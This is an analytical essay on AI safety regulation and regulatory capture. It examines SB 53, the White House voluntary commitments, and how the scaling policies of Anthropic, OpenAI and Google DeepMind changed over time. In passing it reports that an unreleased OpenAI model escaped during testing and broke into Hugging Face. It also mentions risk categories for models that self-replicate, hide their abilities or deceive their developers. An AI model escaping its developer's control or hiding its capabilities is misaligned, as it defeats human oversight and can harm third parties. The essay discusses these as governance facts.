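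That experience led to the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which Yandle illustrated with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Yandle argues that durable regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists' moral case gives politicians something they can defend in public, while the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also help with enforcement by watching for bars that open illegally.

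The most useful part of the theory for judging AI laws is Yandle's observation that a rule's commercial supporters care more about its details than its principle. A ban on Sunday drinking would have served the Baptists' purpose better than a ban on Sunday sales, but it would not have helped the bootleggers, who wanted less competition without a drop in drinking. A reader of an AI bill can likewise look for a clause that does little for the stated purpose and a lot for one supporter.

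Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning exhaust gases, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States. Miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage, because their customers had to buy scrubbers anyway.

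A mixed coalition is weak evidence against a law, though. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review by an economist who had served in several administrations, found such coalitions to be universal. If good laws attract them as readily as bad ones, finding one behind an AI bill shows only that the bill had political support. A company can propose a sound rule for profit or a useless one in good faith. Self-interest is still a good reason to check the proposer's facts, especially its claims about how well the practice works and how much it costs.

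### What researchers know about capture in AI policy

AI researchers mostly define regulatory capture by its results. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), capture requires a policy outcome that is against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. A selfish proposal that produces a good law is therefore not capture. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes powerful organisations using regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves". On either definition, a critic has to show that a law is bad or unjust before calling it captured, so the label can't be used as evidence against the law.

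Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think US policy was captured, and most were more worried about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. But a former congressional staffer said that large companies may want their existing practices made law so that they can avoid further spending on compliance while forcing "competitors . . . to be operating at that level."

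Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. A think-tank executive said developers weren't trying to protect their products through regulation because they had not yet made them a commercial success, a reason that no longer applies. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point about the largest laggards.

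Fifteen of the 17 pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence what lawmakers consider and how. Some worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments would set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that such influence is not always harmful, but it means a legislature looking for a model may find the leading companies' own documents first.

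Other research is broader but has little to do with leaders and laggards. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. All three are arguments for less regulation, whereas Anthropic is accused of wanting more. The counts also reflect what journalists reported, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

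In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply, evade the rule or leave the market, and the government decides whether to enforce it. One possible result is that some firms comply while others evade, which distorts competition. A leading company that backed the law to burden its rivals would then pay to comply while they did not. The evidence is a stylised model with historical examples from fields such as privacy and competition law.

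Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), his reasons are rapid innovation, the industry's information advantage and the concentration of resources in a few firms. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they apply to nearly any AI law, so they don't help identify the bad ones. None of this research measures how often making a voluntary practice compulsory has burdened rivals without helping the public.

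### Six tests

That leaves the laws themselves, which six questions can help to sort:

1. Does the public benefit exceed the total added cost?
2. Does the text require anything new of the company that proposed it?
3. Does it stop that company from lowering its own standard?
4. Does it set an outcome, or does it prescribe the proposer's method?
5. Did the proposer back versions that would have cost it more?
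6. Do late adopters get time, exemptions or cheaper ways to comply?

Only the question comparing the law's benefits with its costs directly addresses whether the law is worth having. The answers about new duties, lower standards and costlier versions are mostly evidence of what the proposer wanted. The answers about method and late adopters help show whether rivals pay more than the law's purpose requires.

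A law's total cost should include every firm's added cost, the government's cost of enforcement and whatever customers lose if models become more expensive or arrive later. Profit that moves from one firm to another cancels out, so a good law can still involve a large cost shift. For example, the version of the testing law that prevents $50 million of harm for $41 million is still a good law if enforcement and customers' losses total less than $9 million.

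This calculation is weak because nobody knows the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the benefit falls from $50 million to $5 million and the same law becomes a waste of money. Companies that want the law may also supply much of the evidence about the danger. The benefit can also be negative, as in Laufer and colleagues' model of weak minimum standards. An exact-looking total can hide these problems, so it is more honest to state how likely or costly a disaster would have to be for the law to pay for itself.

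**New duties for the proposer.** If a company proposes a law that would only require it to document what it already does, supporting that law costs it little. Accepting a duty it does not yet meet is better evidence of good faith, because the company has to spend money to comply.

Yet a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres in the early 1990s to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81% to $86.6 million. Anyone looking only at the company's own restricted land would have concluded that the rules hurt it. AI developers are less likely to profit this way from testing requirements, because the cost of testing is mostly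 fixed and does little to raise prices.

**Lowering the standard.** A law that requires what a company already does still takes away its freedom to do less later, unless the company can lower the standard on its own. A company that must follow its own safety policy gives up little if it can rewrite that policy whenever it likes. It gives up much more if the state sets the standard or a regulator must approve any weakening of the policy.

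Lowering a standard can look the same as replacing a bad one. Yandle noted that a technology protected by regulation can become obsolete, leaving the protected firms held back by their own rules. AI tests may also go out of date quickly. A law that stopped a developer from dropping a test could keep it paying for one that no longer detects anything, and this would still count as a firm commitment to safety.

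**Outcome or method.** Yandle traces rules that require the proposer's own method as far back as Magna Carta, in which London's weavers obtained a rule that all cloth in the realm must match the London dimensions, so they had nothing to change. A rule that sets an outcome instead lets firms that don't yet meet it look for a cheaper way to do so. When regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, a single target for the whole plant could have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost.

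Regulators may prescribe a method for reasons other than favouring the companies that already use it. Yandle also found that regulators have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. AI regulators also can't wait to see whether a model contributes to a catastrophe before judging its developer, so they may have to require tests and security measures. It then matters whether the law accepts other methods that work equally well, and whether whoever proposed the requirement owns or controls the method it names.

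A law stricter than the leader's own practice costs the leader more without widening the cost shift, as the earlier invented example showed. A leader that wanted only to burden its rival would have little reason to ask for such a law, so its support is some evidence that it wants the safety practice for other reasons.

That evidence is weaker when the support is insincere or tactical. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and a company risks nothing by backing a strict bill that has no chance of passing. A company may also accept a costly rule to avoid a worse one. According to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, one of Microsoft's aims in a Washington State debate over facial recognition was to rule out a ban. In 2018 the company had called for a law requiring documentation, independent testing and human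 review of consequential decisions. Its proposals were a burden compared with no law, but a much smaller one than a ban.

**Late adopters.** A developer without a testing team may need a year or more to build one. If a short delay would do little harm, refusing it mostly helps competitors who already have a team. Shared tests, approved outside testers and exemptions for models that pose little danger can also lower the late adopter's costs without giving up much protection. Yandle treats stricter limits for new plants than for old ones as a clue that commercial interests influenced a rule. Grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever existed before the rule, are a similar clue. The AI equivalent would be a law that required tests of every newcomer's model but exempted equally dangerous models already on sale.

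Leniency can also favour a company, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees counted an exemption for particular companies as a form of capture. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it. If an exempt company's models are as dangerous as everyone else's, the public still bears the risk, and a company that lags behind on safety has captured the law.

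## Whether the leading developers already follow the practices they would see made law

The claim that making voluntary safety practices law would cost the leading developers almost nothing assumes that they already do what the law would require. Two sets of promises let us check this assumption. Sixteen companies made the same eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since scored how well each can show that it kept them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published scaling policies and revised them repeatedly, and the dated versions show what they promised and what they later withdrew.

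### The White House commitments

Eight companies joined the original seven signatories in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so they expected from the start that law might replace the promises. They faced no penalty if they stopped keeping them before then.

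The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other models then on the market. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without being covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it also applied to companies well behind the frontier.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. It counts only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

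OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic means little because it is a single indicator and the two scorers initially disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

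| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, using staff and outside experts | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
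| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently on the promise to secure model weights. Their 17% average counts Palantir as one of 11 companies with zero, but their detailed score sheet gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with zero. Either way, the companies' average score on this promise is low.

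### What the scores can show

A company earned a point if it published enough evidence to meet a fairly low bar, so a zero means only that the researchers found no such evidence. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights. Some of the 11 zeros may therefore belong to companies with excellent security.

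A company that protects its weights but has said nothing about it scores zero, and so does a company with no protection. The score therefore doesn't show who would pay for a law, since the first company would have to do some paperwork and the second would have to set up a security programme.

The scores can also overstate what companies do. Every company earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium. Many received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images only because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

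The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce had claimed credit for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but had not said that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta had counted its published material on its models' capabilities and limitations as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers took such sharing to mean something beyond publication.

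The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they had never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose this in future. It is the most important missing fact, because any law's added cost has to be measured against it.

A later study scored safety frameworks instead of the White House promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judged twelve companies' frameworks against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. A law requiring all of those best practices would therefore cost most of the twelve a good deal, even though each practice was already in at least one company's framework.

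### Who would have paid

Red-teaming is the practice that best fits the critics' account. Anthropic and OpenAI earned full marks, and only they showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the promise names. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce gave no evidence of red-teaming. A law requiring it would have cost Anthropic and OpenAI little beyond the expense of proving they complied, while any of the six that had done no testing would have had to build a programme from scratch.

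But most of those six don't compete with Anthropic at the frontier, and a law limited to the most capable models might not have applied to them. Google and Meta, which are closer rivals, already used both staff and outside testers and fell short only on the range of risks covered, so their added cost would have been that of some extra tests. The study doesn't cover xAI, which never signed and may have had to change more.

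All 16 companies publicly described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, so a law requiring this would have imposed no new cost on any of them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations, so a law requiring those would have imposed a new duty on the other 11, including Microsoft, which ranked fourth overall.

Weight security is an exception to the pattern, because almost every signatory lagged and no company met all three indicators. Only Anthropic reported a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model, but it had not shown that it limited access to the weights to staff who needed it. OpenAI and Microsoft had shown that they limited access, but reported no insider-threat programme. If the public record is a fair guide, a law requiring all three measures would have imposed new costs even on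 the leaders, and companies that met none of the indicators would have had to pay for all three. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to guard. A developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to keep them secret after release, so the burden on it would depend on whether the law, like the promise, covered only unreleased models.

Anthropic earned full marks on five of the eight promises, more than any other company, so the critics' premise fits the company they accuse better than any other. But it scored zero on applying AI to society's greatest challenges, where IBM and Salesforce were among the leaders. If Congress had made that promise compulsory, Anthropic would have been among the companies furthest behind.

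### The promises that became law

Parts of the promises on testing and weight security became mandatory within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to tell the federal government how they protected their weights and what their red-teaming had found. It did not require any red-teaming, so a company that tested heavily had more to report than one that hardly tested, and reporting could cost the leader more.

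President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Pistillo records, about 15 months after Biden issued it. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, but developers were again free to decide what to tell the federal government about their tests and security.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 turned the promise to mark AI-generated content into law. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a free detection tool. The eight signatories that made audio or image models scored 84% on this promise on average. Six of them sat on the steering committee of the main industry coalition for content labelling, so they had helped write the standard they followed. Apple had shown no evidence of keeping the promise. Among the signatories, most of the law's cost would therefore have fallen on Apple, which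 could easily afford it. Companies that never signed may bear a larger cost.

California's SB 53 made public reporting a legal duty and developers' self-written safety frameworks binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) covers the law's implementation.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

The White House scores capture a single date. Scaling policies show movement over time, and Anthropic's has moved the most.

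Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

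Anthropic's first major revision of its safety policy, in October 2024, loosened some parts and tightened others. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a rule that evaluators spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggered further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and by requiring a positive argument that a model was far from each threshold instead of relying on tests fixed in advance.

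Anthropic also admitted to four shortfalls under the old rules, and its page of policy updates still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations had finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged the risk minimal and made the rules more flexible. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. It also shows that the company could miss its own requirement and then relax it, which a legal duty would not have allowed.

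In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help states' weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements so that safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had made that exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

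Anthropic reasoned that weapons knowledge was more likely to be misused by many users getting past the filters than by one employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month it first activated ASL-3, just as meeting the standard was about to become a burden.

The largest change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

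What remains of the pause depends on competitors. The policy covers models able to automate AI research, and sets out three situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions and will delay until it can.
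- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to pausing in the hardest case, when a reckless competitor is level or ahead. Anthropic has promised only to consider a pause seriously in that case.

The same revision added duties. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it publicly grades its progress on those goals. It also promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to demand outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them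 to at least 200 employees instead. It also agreed to disclose where it had redacted the public version. The July text was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. The roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target.

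### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic presented the revision as a response to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

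In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Some higher safeguards also looked impossible for any company acting alone. Anthropic cited security researchers at RAND, who had described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

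What a law could achieve depends on which of these explanations is true. If competition was the problem, a law binding every developer would solve it. If the safeguards don't exist yet, the same law would either stop every developer or require something nobody can do. If the tests can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator would face the same uncertainty as the company.

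Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The text of the old policy largely supports the criticism, since by Anthropic's own account the policy applied regardless of what other developers did. It is harder to show that the company became less safe in February 2026, because it withdrew a promise about the future but kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause alone, "has not yet arisen".

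### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its policy depend on competitors in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the original version, from December 2023, it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the revision, it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). The old framework rated a model's risk after safeguards, while the new one rates what the model can do before them, so the retreat was smaller than it sounds.

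The clause about rivals did loosen OpenAI's requirements, by letting it adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions for doing so, which are to confirm first that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

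The revision's other changes were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped evaluating models specifically for persuasion, on which recent models had already reached "medium" risk, and had added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risks. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it said so little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

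In 2026 OpenAI moved the other way. During testing, one of its unreleased models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and began to rewrite the framework. It also required a new form of monitoring for the later training of its most capable models. The system checks every token (a small chunk of text that a model processes) and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

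According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by September that Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make such practices its own formal policy.

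Google DeepMind appears to have steadily tightened its safety framework. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The second, in February 2025, addressed models that might deceive their developers about their goals (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025 the company sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities and explained more fully how it decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

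Google DeepMind released the latest version of its framework in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's retreat. It adds an earlier tier of capability, so that the company starts assessing and reducing some risks before they become critical. It also raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, with new measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats both as the update's main changes. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders a year before the update.

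### What the companies would do without a law

The three histories are decent evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises. Two of the three companies made their rivals' behaviour a factor in their own policies. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Rost also blamed competitive pressure in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and rated AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on most of six measures of good governance, though these are one analyst's judgments.

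There is much less evidence that competition has weakened the safeguards the leading developers already have in place. Most of what Anthropic gave up in 2026 was a promise about protections it had not yet built. OpenAI's monitoring became more expensive, and Google raised its security standard while facing the same competition. An embarrassing incident seems to have changed OpenAI's practice more than competition did.

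The baseline depends on what a law would require. It is probably close to current practice for testing and reporting that the leaders already do. In the invented case with a $40 million testing programme, the leader's added cost would then be near $3 million and the laggard's near $38 million, as the critics suppose. But the leader has no head start on protections that nobody has built. If such a safeguard cost $200 million and neither company would have built it alone, a law requiring it would cost each of them $200 million plus the cost of proving compliance, and the cost shift would be zero.

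Some safeguards fall between these extremes because a leader uses them now but might drop them if its rivals never adopt them. Anthropic's argument that competition could make it "dial back" its safety work concerns these safeguards. When the company made that argument for SB 53 in 2025, it was only a prediction from a firm that wanted the law. The February 2026 revision is stronger evidence, since Anthropic drew real criticism for withdrawing its promise to pause. Still, withdrawing a promise costs no money and shows only that the company wants the freedom to do less later.

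A law that Anthropic asks for could also trigger the competitor clause in its own policy. Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors if they can all show that their most capable models are safe. If the law made them all able to show this, Anthropic would be bound by its policy as well as by the law, at least until it rewrote the policy.

By 2026 both California and the European Union also had rules for frontier developers, and a company that expected more rules would have had reason to tighten its practices early. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Separate documents make it easier to see what each company claims to do by choice, but not whether it made that choice to prepare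 for regulation, as Google may have done when it tightened some of its practices.

Whether a company already follows a practice can also change within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, so a legislature copying the leaders' published practices would have had little reason to require it. By September, the legislature could have called the monitoring an existing industry practice. If it had required the monitoring, a rival without anything comparable would have needed up to a fifth more computing for the work covered. OpenAI applies the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, so the cost rises with use and, unlike the cost of testing before release, could raise a rival's prices.

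## California's SB 53, which made self-written safety frameworks binding

SB 53 is a good test of the claim about cost because the people who wrote and backed it said it turned existing practices into law. State Senator Scott Wiener added safety frameworks to the bill in July 2025. His office wrote in the press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the requirements "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers". When Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, Dario Amodei told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that testing for the largest risks and being open about the tests was "something that Anthropic actually already does". He argued that if Anthropic could do this while growing fast, other large companies could too. He also said the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

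Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### What the statute requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are five to eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

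The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

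A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

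With each new model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

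The law bars developers from retaliating against whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors, and an engineer on another team who came across a danger might not qualify.

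The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, as Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* points out.

| Duty | What leaders already did | What the law added for them | Cheapest way for a laggard to comply |
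|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Published one voluntarily | Fines for breaking it, and written reasons for changing it | A short, loosely worded framework |
| Publish a report with each model | Published system cards | Very little, because a system card counts | Summaries of the few assessments its framework requires |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | Had no state office to send them to | A new filing, usually every three months | Short filings based on few assessments |
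| Report critical safety incidents | Had no state office to report to | A new duty that rarely applies | The same duty |

Anthropic's statement that the bill would formalise existing practice is therefore right about the two most important duties. It is less accurate about the filings, because no developer could have been reporting regularly to a state office that had no system for receiving reports.

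### Who already had a framework

All five companies that Brookings named had published a framework before Newsom signed the bill. So had Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, which the law may also cover. No covered developer is known to have written its first framework because of SB 53. Mistral, Zhipu and Minimax still had none, but the law requires one from them only if they exceed both its computing and revenue thresholds.

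The Legislature declared in the statute's findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The law was meant to improve disclosure more than to create frameworks where there were none.

This weakens the accusation against Anthropic. The critics are right that publishing a framework cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, but the same was true for its main rivals. The requirement could shift costs only onto developers that didn't already publish a framework, and nearly all large American developers already did.

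The companies differed more in what they disclosed. At the end of 2024, Microsoft had not published safety evaluations like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it still had not done so by 2026, SB 53 would have required it to start publishing summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, an expense it could easily afford.

The law seems to have changed how the leading developers organise their documents. OpenAI and Anthropic now handle their legal duties in separate documents, which could limit their legal exposure. If a company commits to less in its legal framework than in its scaling policy, it could argue that breaking a promise made only in the scaling policy does not break the law. A court might disagree, because the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A scaling policy seems to fit that definition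 whatever the company calls it.

SB 53 also did not stop Anthropic from weakening its policy. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked the required safeguards. If the old policy counted as its framework under the law, the company had to publish the new text and a justification for the change, which it did.

### What compliance costs

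The bill's sponsors, a group of advocacy organisations, argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes this argument and estimates what the bill would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff.

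As a rough comparison, a compliance team as expensive as the department's would cost a developer $2 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. For a company the size of OpenAI or Google, the cost would be too small to affect its prices or its decision to stay in the market. This estimate covers only paperwork, not any testing that a company promises in its framework and would not otherwise have done.

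The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the burden would be much heavier. In its letter, it objected that developers would have to plan for every conceivable misuse, that publishing so much detail could expose business secrets, and that startups would have to divert money from innovation. The worry about secrets has some merit, although the law lets companies redact them. The complaint about startups is weaker, because the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work. The group also objected to a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, which is not in the final law.

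### Why a laggard can comply cheaply

The main weakness of the claim that SB 53 shifts costs onto rivals is that the law lets each company write its own standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" and says developers need only disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company that does little can apparently comply by honestly disclosing that.

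Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and to delay release until its safeguards withstand 1,000 hours of attacks. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing in light of the circumstances". If the first developer releases a model after only 900 hours of attacks, it has broken its framework and may be fined. The second could release a model without testing it and still argue that it had followed its framework, which only required it to consider testing.

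The reporting duties work in a similar way. A developer's public reports summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for, and its filings with the state cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use. The more a company tests, the more it has to report, and the more statements it makes that somebody could later call false. (The law does protect reasonable statements made in good faith.)

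In the earlier invented example, the cost shift was only $1 million a year under a law of this kind, compared with $35 million under a standard set by the state.

The fines are also small compared with the cost of serious testing. If a company promises a $40 million testing programme but spends only $5 million on it, it saves $35 million. Even at the maximum penalty, the state would have to prove 35 separate violations to cancel that saving. With the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill, four violations would have been enough.

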